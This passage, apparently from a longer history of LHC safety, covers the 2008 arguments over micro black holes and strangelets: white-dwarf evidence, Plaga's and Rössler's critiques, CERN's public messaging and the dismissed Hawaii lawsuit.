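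The calculation treats the fastest cosmic rays as protons, but some are heavier nuclei. The energy of a nucleus is divided among its protons and neutrons, so it needs far more total energy for each of them to match a proton in the LHC, and rays with that much energy are scarcer. Ellis and colleagues noted that if all the rays were heavier nuclei, their estimate would fall by a factor of roughly the number of protons and neutrons in each. For iron that factor is 56, which would still leave the equivalent of nearly 2,000 LHC programmes.

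This count does not rule out danger from neutral black holes, because those made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth. A 14 TeV black hole would cross it in about a twentieth of a second. Giddings and Mangano estimated that gravity alone would need about three million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth to stop it, more than 200 times the planet's diameter. Most black holes from the LHC would escape too, because the quarks that made them would rarely have exactly opposite motions. But a few might emerge too slowly to leave the Earth, at less than 11 kilometres per second.

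### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

Giddings had started working on the problem because the 2001 paper had raised so many questions. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist and member of LSAG, joined him in the second half of 2007. They set aside all the reasons for expecting a black hole to decay and asked what a stable one would do inside the Earth.

The rate at which it gains mass depends on how large an area it captures matter from, how dense the matter is, and how fast the two move past each other:

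growth rate = π × (capture radius)² × density × speed

At first the black hole is so small that it slips through atoms. It grows only when it passes close enough to a nucleus for its gravity to overcome the electrical forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach is wider than an atom, matter flows in from all sides, at a rate limited by the speed of sound in the material. Giddings and Mangano chose the assumptions that gave the fastest growth. For example, they assumed that the black hole would swallow every captured nucleus whole, and that the solid parts of the Earth would resist its growth no more than a perfect fluid would.

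The result depends mainly on the number of dimensions, because the strong form of gravity reaches only about as far as the extra dimensions are wide. If there are six dimensions, counting time as one, the two extra ones could be about half a millimetre across. With seven, the extra dimensions would be a few millionths of a millimetre across, and with eight or more they would be smaller than an atom. At distances greater than the width of the extra dimensions, the black hole attracts matter only with ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a small mass.

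With eight or more dimensions, a black hole would need about 100 billion years to become dangerous, and by then it would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes. With seven dimensions it would need at least six billion years, longer than the Sun is expected to last, but with six the minimum was only tens of thousands of years. The five-dimensional case requires space to be strongly curved, or "warped", because otherwise the extra dimension would be too large to have escaped notice. For the most dangerous five-dimensional version that experiments still allowed, the minimum was 300,000 years.

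These times are lower bounds, and the Earth could survive far longer. On these figures, nobody alive in 2008 was in danger, whatever the number of dimensions. But few people would accept the Earth's destruction in 300,000 years, and Giddings and Mangano called such times "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so they needed evidence that black holes of this kind do not exist.

### Why the black hole would have to be neutral

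Quarks carry electric charge, so most black holes made by colliding them would start out charged. Any charged particle loses energy as it passes through matter, at a rate that does not depend on what the particle is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth could stop a black hole with one unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun could stop one of well over 100 TeV. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, then cosmic rays must already have left billions of them in the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been harmed.

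This argument fails if the black hole quickly loses its charge, as theory predicts it would. The strong electric field around it should create pairs of particles, and the black hole would absorb those with the opposite charge. Physicists call this the Schwinger mechanism, and it relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism without evaporating through Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that could happen, but they said that present knowledge did not strictly rule it out, and went on to consider neutral black holes.

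### Evidence from dead stars

To test whether neutral black holes were harmless, they studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf can pack the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs a similar mass into one about 20 kilometres across.

A neutron star would stop a neutral black hole almost immediately. It was less obvious whether a white dwarf would, and Giddings and Mangano worked this out in detail. A line through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass passes through about 13 billion tonnes of matter per square centimetre, compared with about 11,000 tonnes for the Earth. Stopping a black hole of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could conceivably make, would take up to 0.7 billion tonnes per square centimetre in five dimensions, 6.5 billion in six and 20 billion in seven. The seven-dimensional case requires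 a white dwarf at least a tenth heavier than the Sun, but the heaviest black holes matter less there because they would need more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth.

Their density would make neutron stars the better test, but a charged cosmic ray entering their strong magnetic fields radiates away much of its energy before it reaches the surface. Even in the weakest neutron-star fields astronomers had observed, most protons would arrive with barely enough energy to match the LHC. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hitting the ordinary star would make neutral black holes, which could fly on into the neutron star unaffected by its field. But the number produced depends on how many of the rays are protons, which astronomers did not know for certain. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also pass through the field and make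 black holes in the neutron star, but nobody had yet detected them at the energies required.

The main evidence therefore came from white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields. The uncertainty about cosmic rays mattered much less for these stars, because even if every ray were an iron nucleus, each star would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, and one would be enough to destroy it. During the slowest stage of growth, a black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. The table compares the shortest time the Earth could survive after trapping a black hole with the longest time a dense star could.

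| Dimensions, counting time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most dangerous version) | 300,000 years | Decades (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | About 1,000 years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

Giddings and Mangano named eight white dwarfs with suitable masses and magnetic fields. The stars' masses ranged from slightly less than the Sun's to a quarter more, and their ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. If black holes could consume the Earth in tens or hundreds of thousands of years, none of these stars should still exist.

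The argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong form to its ordinary one, not on knowing the number of dimensions or on space having one of the shapes in the table. If that distance is below about 20 millionths of a millimetre, a black hole grows too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 millionths of a millimetre, white dwarfs should have disappeared. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

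The safety case was less fragile than Johnson implied when he objected that it had narrowed to eight particular stars. Giddings and Mangano offered those white dwarfs as examples from larger surveys. Astronomers infer a white dwarf's mass and age from its light, and one measurement suggested a lower mass for the oldest of the eight. Leaving that star out would not have mattered much, because three of the others were still at least about a billion years old. A mistake in the theory of how black holes stop or grow would have mattered more than a mistake about one star, because it could have affected all eight.

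### What RHIC had added on strangelets

LSAG's case on strangelets relied on measurements from RHIC and did not use white dwarfs. In 1999 the Brookhaven committee had to predict what RHIC would produce, but by 2008 physicists had eight years of data from it.

Ellis and colleagues based their comparison with an ice cube in a furnace on a model that had matched those data well. The model treats the debris of a collision as a very hot gas, and uses the gas's temperature and its excess of matter over antimatter to predict how many particles of each kind will appear. It gave the right numbers even for rare particles with three strange quarks. The temperature at RHIC was about 1.6 trillion degrees, whereas a strangelet, like an ordinary nucleus, should fall apart at some tens of billions.

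In the model, each proton or neutron added to a clump of matter makes it about 300 times rarer under LHC conditions. Ellis and colleagues calculated that an ordinary nucleus of ten such particles would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ times as common as a single one. They expected at most about 10¹⁰ suitable lead collisions in ten years, each producing hundreds of protons and neutrons, so the chance of making even one such nucleus in this way was about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still.

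They also argued that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The debris from its collisions would be at least as hot. Because the collisions were more energetic, they would also spread the protons and neutrons from the original nuclei more thinly, leaving less material to form a strangelet.

RHIC's data also removed some older worries. In a theory called distillation, a cooling lump of quark-gluon plasma might keep its strange quarks and shed the others. This would require a long-lived plasma with many protons and neutrons, but the plasma at RHIC had few and fell apart within 10⁻²³ seconds.

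Adrian Kent had pointed out that the Moon's survival shows little if gold nuclei can make strangelets and iron nuclei cannot. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model described the results for both copper and gold. This makes a hidden difference between iron and gold less plausible but does not quite rule one out, because the measurements were of known particles, not strangelets.

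Direct searches for strangelets gave the case for safety only limited support. An experiment at RHIC had found none and set an upper limit of one per million head-on gold collisions. Applied to 10¹⁰ collisions at the LHC, that limit would still allow 10,000 strangelets. The much lower estimates come from the model, so the case for safety depends on whether the model holds at higher energies and for a form of matter nobody has seen. LSAG proposed a first test of the model that would need a thousand lead collisions at the LHC, and CERN's physicists planned to run it as soon as those collisions began.

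### Who wrote the reviews and who checked them

LSAG had five members: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. They described the 2003 panel's members as independent experts but did not describe themselves that way. According to Johnson, CERN never presented LSAG as independent.

Accounts of the group's membership differ because its report exists in two versions. The original, released in June 2008, listed all five as members of CERN's Theory Division. A revision dated 18 September, which also added an appendix on strangelets, gave Tkachev's permanent address as the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Johnson noted the change and pointed to another scientific paper that gave Tkachev's institution as CERN. In either version, at least four of the five worked for CERN, whose machine they were assessing, and Tkachev had close ties to it.

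The groups also overlapped. Mangano co-wrote both the LSAG report and the black hole study it relied on. Giddings did not work for CERN while writing that study, but in 2006 CERN had approved a visiting position that Giddings took up in 2009. The two did consult widely, and thanked about 35 colleagues, including astronomers who advised them on white dwarfs and neutron stars.

In May 2008 CERN's Scientific Policy Committee received both documents. Five people wrote its assessment, including Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, and Peter Braun-Munzinger, an expert on heavy-ion collisions. Few people could have been better qualified, but each was checking a conclusion drawn from his own research. LSAG had cited 't Hooft's work for the argument that a black hole can decay even without Hawking radiation, and Braun-Munzinger's for the model behind the furnace comparison.

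Support also came from outside CERN. A leading physics journal, Physical Review D, accepted the black hole study. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed the LSAG report, as did Britain's Institute of Physics. Three physicists in Frankfurt wrote their own paper reviewing the arguments and adding new ones. Some other support was weaker. Park concluded in one paragraph that the LHC was safe, in words almost identical to those of Giddings and Mangano, and thanked them both. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to how many people had independently checked a calculation that ran to almost 90 pages.

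Ellis later told Physics World that there was "no scientific motivation for these reviews" and called them "a foregone conclusion", but added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that the safety arguments were valid. Johnson, in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), took the phrase "a foregone conclusion" as apparent confirmation that CERN's physicists had worked towards a result they had already chosen. It could also mean that the cosmic-ray argument had convinced them long before the reviews. Even so, reviewers who regard the answer as settled are less likely to look hard for mistakes.

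### From "no risk of any significance" to "no conceivable danger"

Johnson also charged that the claims had grown stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. LSAG, relying on their work, wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger". The Scientific Policy Committee went further. It called LSAG's work "proof", described the astronomical data as "irrefutable" and said that they excluded "any possibility" of danger. In Johnson's summary, a disaster had gone from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible without any new evidence.

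The quotations are accurate, but they simplify the history. The 2003 panel had already said that black holes did not present "a conceivable risk", five years before Giddings and Mangano first wrote on the subject. LSAG presented its conclusion as a restatement of the 2003 panel's. CERN's language had been close to absolute from the start, but the evidence it offered in support changed between 2003 and 2008.

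LSAG also had reason to be more confident than a single sentence from Giddings and Mangano would justify. Their study of dense stars assumed that all the usual reasons for expecting a black hole to decay were wrong, while LSAG was judging the whole case, in which those reasons still counted. LSAG added new arguments but kept the one based on Hawking radiation, although Johnson wrote in 2017 that CERN had stopped relying on it. LSAG's summary still states that any black holes should decay by Hawking radiation before they reach the walls of the detector. For LSAG to be wrong about the danger, every argument for decay would have to fail. The black hole would also have to lose its charge, and then grow quickly in the Earth even though similar ones had left the white dwarfs intact.

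The chances of these failures can't simply be multiplied together, because several of the arguments depend on quantum theory, and one deep mistake could undermine more than one of them. The evidence from white dwarfs is valuable because it does not depend on black holes decaying, but it came from one study by two people.

Some of Johnson's criticism stands. LSAG wrote that nature had already run about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth "and the planet still exists", but explained only later in its report why a neutral black hole might have passed straight through the Earth. A reader who stopped early would have seen only an argument that LSAG knew was incomplete. The phrase "no conceivable danger" also cannot be literally true, because Giddings and Mangano had conceived of a danger in detail to test it.

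The committee's word "proof" is harder to defend, because its argument depended on estimates of the masses and ages of stars and on a theory of how an unobserved object would behave inside them. Johnson went too far, though, in complaining that the committee had cited the Sun. Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun's survival as evidence in the case of charged black holes, although Johnson said they never used it.

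None of the three documents gave a probability that the LHC's black holes would destroy the Earth. Leaving it out avoided the mistakes Kent had found in the earlier reviews, but readers could not tell what "significant" meant, or whether the remaining risk was closer to one in a million or one in a trillion.

CERN made the LSAG report and the black hole study public in June 2008, less than three months before the collider was due to start. Seven weeks later a German astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, posted a paper arguing that the two documents had not ruled out every possible disaster.

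## 2008: public alarm and the outside critics

Plaga posted his paper on 10 August 2008, a month before CERN planned to send the first beam around the LHC. By then the fear of a black hole had spread well beyond physics. In the week before that date, The Times, The Guardian, The Independent, Time and CNN all reported the fear, although CNN quoted a physicist who called it "baloney". The collider appeared in the world's press more than 4,000 times, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts "Doomsday" Scenarios in Perspective*.

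Some people working on the LHC received death threats, and others got emails and phone calls demanding that they stop. On 9 September, Romania's small Conservative Party protested outside the European Commission's office in Bucharest. In India, a 16-year-old girl reportedly took her own life on 10 September after television predictions of doomsday distressed her.

CERN planned no collisions that day. Its operators only had to steer protons around the ring, so the disaster the objectors feared could not yet have begun. Few viewers can have known this. John Ellis of LSAG later said he suspected that many had tuned in only to see "whether or not we would be blown to smithereens" (Dacey, 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*).

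### How many people were worried

On 14 August Ellis told an audience at CERN about an opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. Johnson, who described the talk, did not name the pollster or give the question or the sample, and the published abstract of Ellis's *The LHC is safe* does not mention the poll.

Ellis may have meant an online poll that asked, "Is the giant particle smasher worth the risk?" Cryptic Philosopher's *The end is nigh* (2008), a blog post, made fun of it on 30 June without giving the host or the result. If Ellis meant this poll, it is poor evidence of public opinion, because anyone who saw it could choose to vote. A similar poll on the Guardian's website asked readers whether they were worried or thought the idea was "scientifically illiterate, millenarian twaddle", according to the science fiction site File 770. The blogger Cheryl Morgan,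 in *A Nation of Doomsayers*, reported that 25 to 30 per cent of the votes so far were for the black hole.

Shortly after the collider started, UMR Research ran a proper survey of 750 adults in New Zealand. Accounts of the result differ. Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008) reported that 27 per cent were moderately to very concerned that a black hole would end the world, and 8 per cent were very concerned. But Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* seems to apply the 27 per cent only to the 53 per cent who had followed the news fairly closely. That would be about 14 per cent of the whole sample, which fits better with the "more than 10 per cent" in the New Zealand Herald. On either reading, a substantial minority were at least moderately concerned, but most people were not. UMR did not ask whether the collider was worth the risk, so the survey cannot confirm the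 result Ellis quoted.

### Otto Rössler's five years

Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen led much of the opposition in Germany and Switzerland. He had trained in immunology, become a pioneer of chaos theory and published more than 300 papers, but he was an outsider in particle physics. He wrote that his argument might wait years for a fair hearing because it came from a group "almost devoid of credentials in the field".

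Rössler started with the Schwarzschild metric, general relativity's description of the space around a simple black hole. He reinterpreted it so that the edge of the black hole lies infinitely far from anyone outside. On this reading, radiation from the edge could never get out, so a micro black hole would not evaporate. He also argued that a micro black hole trapped in the Earth would grow exponentially. By his calculation, the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions.

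In July Rössler met Rolf Landua, a CERN physicist. Landua asked Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam, to examine Rössler's argument. Nicolai replied that the paper "would not pass the referee process in a serious journal". He and a colleague, Domenico Giulini, found the argument invalid and self-contradictory. They also said it concerned only general relativity and had no logical connection to the physics of the LHC. Two journals had already rejected Rössler's work.

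The weakest step in Rössler's argument is the infinite distance, because the edge of a black hole is a finite distance away by the usual measure in general relativity. But CERN's case did not depend on refuting that step. Giddings and Mangano had also assumed that black holes never evaporate, and still found that a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth in the five-dimensional case. If black holes grew as fast as Rössler thought, they should also have destroyed white dwarfs sooner.

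CERN's scientists never formally answered Rössler themselves. CERN put the replies by Nicolai and Giulini separately from its other safety material, on a website about its environmental record, which was an odd place for worried readers to have to look.

### Plaga's radiating black hole

Rainer Plaga, a German civil servant who had worked in astrophysics at a Max Planck institute, was harder to dismiss. Writing in a private capacity, he called the study by Giddings and Mangano "excellent" and did not predict a disaster. But in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008), he argued that it had left "a definite residual risk".

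His first argument used a model that the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms published in 2002. The standard calculation of Hawking radiation treats a black hole like a large hot object, whose temperature hardly changes when it emits a particle. But a micro black hole has so little energy that one particle could carry off much of it. Casadio and Harms allowed for this and found that if space has one extra, warped dimension, a micro black hole might radiate very weakly at first and survive much longer than physicists had expected.

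Plaga worked through an example in which the extra dimension has a scale of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre:

1. A black hole with a natural lifetime of about two seconds comes to rest in the Earth.
2. Within about 2.5 milliseconds it has swallowed half a kilogram of matter.
3. Its radiation increases with its mass. At about one kilogram it gives out 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun.
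4. The radiation now pushes back so hard on the surrounding matter that the black hole takes in only as much as it gives out. It stops growing but keeps radiating.

Such a black hole would turn about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation every year, for far longer than the Sun will last. Plaga expected global overheating and earthquakes. Near the surface, the black hole would release as much energy as a major nuclear explosion every second, so he thought it might also cause a local disaster at CERN.

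If Plaga was right, the danger came from the radiation that was supposed to make black holes harmless, and the survival of white dwarfs was no longer reassuring. The same black hole inside a white dwarf would give out only about a ten-thousandth of the energy the star loses as it cools, too little for astronomers to notice. It would also take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star.

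### The reply from Giddings and Mangano

Nineteen days later, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes* that Plaga's power output was too high by a factor of 10²³. The usual formula calculates power from the black hole's radius, and it gives about a tenth of a microwatt for one as wide as Plaga's. His scenario was supposed to have weaker radiation than Hawking predicted, but it produced far more.

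Giddings and Mangano said the discrepancy arose because Plaga had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and size where it did not apply. Under ordinary gravity, a one-kilogram black hole would be extremely small, and small black holes are very hot. With an extra dimension, a black hole of the same mass is far wider and should be much cooler.

Plaga replied that he had calculated the power with Casadio and Harms's formula, not the usual one. He had, but the problem remains because their formula needs a starting value. Plaga took that value from the usual formula at a "critical mass", where the black hole is supposed to start behaving as it would under ordinary gravity. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) later acknowledged that in one example the radius had to shrink by 19 orders of magnitude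 at that point. They concluded that the model needed a better description of the change. The weakness Giddings and Mangano had found was therefore in the model as well as in Plaga's use of it.

The critical mass was also very uncertain. For the extra dimension in Plaga's example, his formulas allow anything from about half a kilogram to 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms, and he chose 190,000 kilograms. At the lowest value, the black hole would evaporate before it could grow. At the highest, its radiation would be too weak to stop its growth, so it would behave much like the stable black holes that the white dwarfs rule out. Plaga's disaster requires a value in between. He said a wide range of values would do, but he had no way to estimate how likely they were.

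Giddings and Mangano made two other objections, in a sentence each. They said their earlier work showed that radiation could not hold back a black hole's growth inside a white dwarf. Plaga answered that this work had assumed there was no Hawking radiation at all. They also thought it implausible that the new calculation would differ so much from Hawking's for black holes this large. Giddings and Mangano had promised to explain both points later, but Johnson found no further reply to Plaga, so the objections remained assertions.

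They also accused Plaga of misquoting them. He had left the word "or" out of a sentence. As Johnson says, the omission hardly mattered, and Plaga corrected it.

### Two later papers

Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, tried to cover every possible black hole by sorting them according to how strongly they radiate:

- A strongly radiating black hole would lose energy at least 10³⁰ times faster than it could gain it.
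- A weakly radiating one would keep an electric charge for long enough that the Sun would have trapped others like it, and the Sun is still there.
- One that did not radiate, but somehow shed its charge, would slow down as it gained mass. Dense stars would trap it, and it would consume them.

The point about slowing down was new and supported Giddings and Mangano's conclusion from white dwarfs, but it did not rebut Plaga's scenario. Koch and colleagues put it in the last group, although its danger comes entirely from radiation and the star would survive. Their argument about weakly radiating black holes does not apply either, because Plaga assumed that a separate process, the Schwinger mechanism, removed the charge almost at once.

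Casadio, Fabi and Harms carried out a more direct test, since two of them had devised the model Plaga used. They calculated how a black hole's mass and speed would change as it moved through the Earth. In their calculations, the black hole either shrank from the start or grew briefly and then evaporated, without reaching the stage of rapid growth. They concluded that a catastrophe would not happen.

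Plaga accepted this calculation for critical masses below about 10,000 kilograms, but said Casadio and colleagues had given no good reason to rule out larger ones. The critical mass depends on the distance at which the extra dimension stops affecting gravity. Casadio and colleagues used one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) as an example and got about 100 kilograms. Experiments allowed distances of up to 44 micrometres, and for that distance Casadio and colleagues gave a limit of 1,000 kilograms. This limit seems to be a mistake, because the mass in their formula rises with the square of the distance. The limit should be roughly 100,000 kilograms, as Plaga calculated. With that critical mass, a black hole would last 0.3 seconds and need only 0.0006 seconds to reach the stage of rapid growth.

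Plaga was therefore right that the paper had not excluded a catastrophe within the model. But the model still had the problem that Giddings and Mangano had identified, and nobody had shown that it described real black holes.

Johnson missed most of this exchange. He wrote that the debate ended with Plaga's rejoinder because Giddings and Mangano did not answer it. He listed the paper by Casadio and colleagues among the endorsements of CERN's position without mentioning that they were examining Plaga's claim, or that Plaga had answered them in August 2009.

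### Black holes too light to calculate

Plaga's second argument was simpler. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that any black hole would have at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, or about 3 TeV if gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. They had good reason to, because their theory becomes unreliable below that mass, but this does not rule out lighter black holes. Plaga suggested that these might interact with matter more weakly than the theory predicts and pass straight through white dwarfs. In the six-dimensional case, he said, weakening the interaction by less than a factor of ten would be enough to undermine the argument from white dwarfs.

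Johnson described this assumption as a minimum size and explained the "Planck scale" as a distance of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. In Plaga's paper, the assumption is a minimum mass, and the Planck scale is the much lower energy at which extra dimensions would make gravity strong. The mistake makes the dispute seem less relevant to the LHC than it was, because the black holes in question would be the lightest and easiest for the collider to make.

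Johnson was right, however, that Giddings and Mangano did not respond to this argument. Koch and colleagues came closest to an answer, although they did not present it as one. In one of their calculations, a black hole absorbs only a fraction of each proton or neutron it passes through. White dwarfs stop the black hole if that fraction is above one ten-millionth, and below that the black hole would take many times the age of the universe to consume the Earth. So a black hole that interacts too weakly for a white dwarf to stop should also grow too slowly to be dangerous. But they kept the fraction constant, whereas Plaga's doubt concerned only the lightest black holes, which might interact more strongly as they gained mass.

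This gap means that the evidence from white dwarfs was less complete than CERN's Scientific Policy Committee claimed when it said that any possibility of danger had been excluded. But the gap is not evidence of danger. If the behavior of the lightest black holes can't be calculated, nobody can show that they would survive and grow, and the reasons for expecting them to decay still apply.

### A proposal to raise the energy in steps

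Plaga did not ask CERN to abandon the LHC. He suggested three precautions, at least for the start-up:

- Raise the collision energy by a factor of about two at a time, and go higher only after checking for signs of danger. CERN planned to begin at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider.
- Avoid running the machine while analysing only a tiny fraction of the collisions. CERN expected to record about one in ten million.
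- Design the detectors and operating procedures to notice a long-lived black hole immediately, so that operators could stop and study the event.

He compared these measures with the safeguards biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in 1975, and said the first would help only in combination with the third. The measures would have cost much less than cancelling the project, but they could not have prevented the disaster he described, in which a trapped black hole becomes dangerous within milliseconds, after which stopping the beams would be useless. Raising the energy in steps helps only if a lower energy produces a harmless warning first, such as black holes that live unexpectedly long but escape from the Earth.

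CERN later reduced the energy for its first long run to 7 TeV, about 3.5 times the previous record. It did so because of technical problems with the machine, not Plaga's proposal.

### How CERN answered the public

CERN was open with its technical case. It had put both safety documents online in June, and the LSAG report appeared in a peer-reviewed journal on 5 September. In 2007, CERN had already told staff, in *The LHC demystified or how to dispel misconceptions about the accelerator*, where to send relatives, neighbours and correspondents who were still worried. LSAG's members also gave talks, such as Urs Wiedemann's *Why the LHC is safe* (2008), which presented the case to physicists at a Swiss research institute in November.

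CERN's public statements left no room for doubt. On 5 September, CERN (2008) quoted its director-general, Robert Aymar, as saying that any suggestion of a risk was "pure fiction". In the New York Times that March, Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the physicists who had proposed large extra dimensions, had also said the worries had no merit, but he explained that quantum physics gives almost anything some tiny probability. The LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up", he said, in a passage that jdrouin (2008) reposted in *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator*. His explanation was more accurate than "pure fiction", but it gave worried readers no idea how small the probability was.

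Some physicists insulted the critics. Brian Cox of the University of Manchester told the Radio Times that the doomsday stories came from "a small group of nutters", and that anyone who thought the LHC would destroy the world was a "twat". A writer on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog objected that probably few people were certain of disaster. Plaga, for one, had claimed only that a risk remained. In his August talk, Ellis called the critics "nuts" and suggested that Walter Wagner was suing to make money, although Wagner had asked the court to stop the collider, not to award damages.

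Ellis had said the talk was meant to give CERN's staff "the ammunition" to convince other people. He told them he was more worried about whether the LHC was safe from humanity than about whether humanity was safe from the LHC. He ended by saying that getting the machine working was "The Best Answer", as his slide put it. "Within a few weeks time, we will know that LSAG was right," he said.

Johnson objected that Ellis must have known this was wrong. In the scenarios Giddings and Mangano had studied, a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for thousands of years, and even the one Rössler described would take about five years. A few quiet weeks could rule out only a sudden disaster like the one Plaga described. Ellis may have been speaking lightly, and he was probably right that a working collider would end most of the public argument. But he was telling his colleagues how to answer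 people's fears, and anyone who had read CERN's own black hole study could have seen the mistake.

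## 2008 to 2012: the lawsuits and why they failed

By the time Ellis gave his talk in August 2008, opponents of the LHC had sued in Hawaii and Zurich. Within weeks they also went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and a German court in Cologne. They lost every case, but several of the courts never considered whether the collider was dangerous.

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | Did the court consider whether the danger was plausible? |
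|---|---|---|---|
| US District Court, Hawaii | A halt to the LHC until US agencies had studied its effects on the environment | Dismissal in September 2008, because the US role was too small | No |
| US Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit | A reversal of the Hawaii decision | Defeat in August 2010, for lack of standing | Briefly |
| Zurich District Court | A halt to the LHC | Dismissal, because CERN had immunity | No |
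| European Court of Human Rights | An emergency order | Refusal in August 2008, without reasons | Unknown |
| German courts, urgent case | An order making Germany press CERN to limit the LHC's energy | Defeats in 2008 and, in the Constitutional Court, in 2010 | Yes |
| German courts, full case | Action by Germany against the experiments | Defeats in Cologne in 2011 and in Münster in 2012 | Yes, on appeal |

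### An environmental law in Hawaii

Walter Wagner, who had earlier sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho filed the first lawsuit in the US federal court in Hawaii on 21 March 2008. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer. Sancho called himself a "leading researcher in the field of Time Theory". Neither had a lawyer. They asked the court to stop the LHC because it might create a black hole, a strangelet or a magnetic monopole that would destroy the Earth.

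Wagner and Sancho sued two US agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, along with CERN and Fermilab, a US government laboratory in Illinois. No US law set safety standards for a collider in Europe, so their case came to depend on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. The statement has to describe the expected effects, the alternatives and ways of reducing the harm. The two agencies had helped pay for the LHC without writing one.

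The Act gave the plaintiffs little power to stop the collider. As Johnson pointed out, a victory would only have required a pause while someone wrote the statement. At most, the plaintiffs could have hoped to use the delay to build public opposition.

The government's lawyers replied in June with several arguments, any one of which would have ended the case. They said the plaintiffs had missed the six-year deadline for suing. According to Tan (2008), a law-review article on the case, the government held that any duty to assess the collider had arisen in 1997 or 1998, when the agencies committed to the project. The lawyers also called the hazards "overly speculative and not credible". They added that the plaintiffs had no injury of their own, since the LHC could harm them only by destroying everyone else too. Finally, they said a court order would not help, because CERN ran the collider.

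CERN did not defend itself in court. The plaintiffs asked the judge, Helen Gillmor, to rule against CERN by default, but the Swiss embassy wrote to the court that CERN disputed its jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered their complaint.

The physicists Sheldon Glashow, Richard Wilson and Frank Wilczek also submitted a brief. Wilczek had brought up strangelets in his 1999 reply to Wagner. Gillmor at first rejected the brief because nothing showed that the three had been involved in it. They resubmitted it with sworn statements, and she accepted it on the day she ruled. Wagner later cited the brief in a way that implied the physicists supported him. Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed another brief on their behalf to tell the appeal court that they did not.

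### Nine per cent of a collider

Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, a week after an electrical fault had shut down the LHC. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), she wrote that the plaintiffs had not explained why a US court had jurisdiction, and she concluded that the environmental law was the only possible basis for it. The plaintiffs had also cited two European policy documents, one on the precautionary principle, but neither was part of US law.

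The question was then whether helping to build the LHC counted as a major federal action. Earlier cases had told judges to look at how much of the money was federal and how much control the government had. The two agencies had contributed $531 million towards a construction cost they put at $5.84 billion:

531 / 5,840 ≈ 9 per cent

In earlier cases, courts had found federal shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 per cent too small. Gillmor noted that other material suggested a higher total cost for the collider, which would have made the federal share smaller. The $8 billion estimate that Tan uses would reduce it to less than 7 per cent.

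The government had even less control than its funding might suggest. Americans had helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors, but the United States was only an observer on the CERN Council and had no vote. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but offered no written evidence. The agencies planned to spend more on running the experiments, including $72 million from the Department of Energy in 2009. Gillmor could not consider that money, because under earlier rulings only funds already handed over counted.

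Gillmor decided that she had no jurisdiction, so she did not rule on standing, the time limit or the physics. But she said the case reflected a disagreement among scientists and wrote, "This extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists." She added that Congress had not meant the environmental law to bring such debates into court, and quoted a Supreme Court ruling that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

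This advice was of little use to American objectors. They could have asked Congress to stop contributing, but the collider's magnets and detectors were already in Geneva, and Gillmor had just dismissed their case partly because their government had no vote at CERN.

### The appeal and the question of standing

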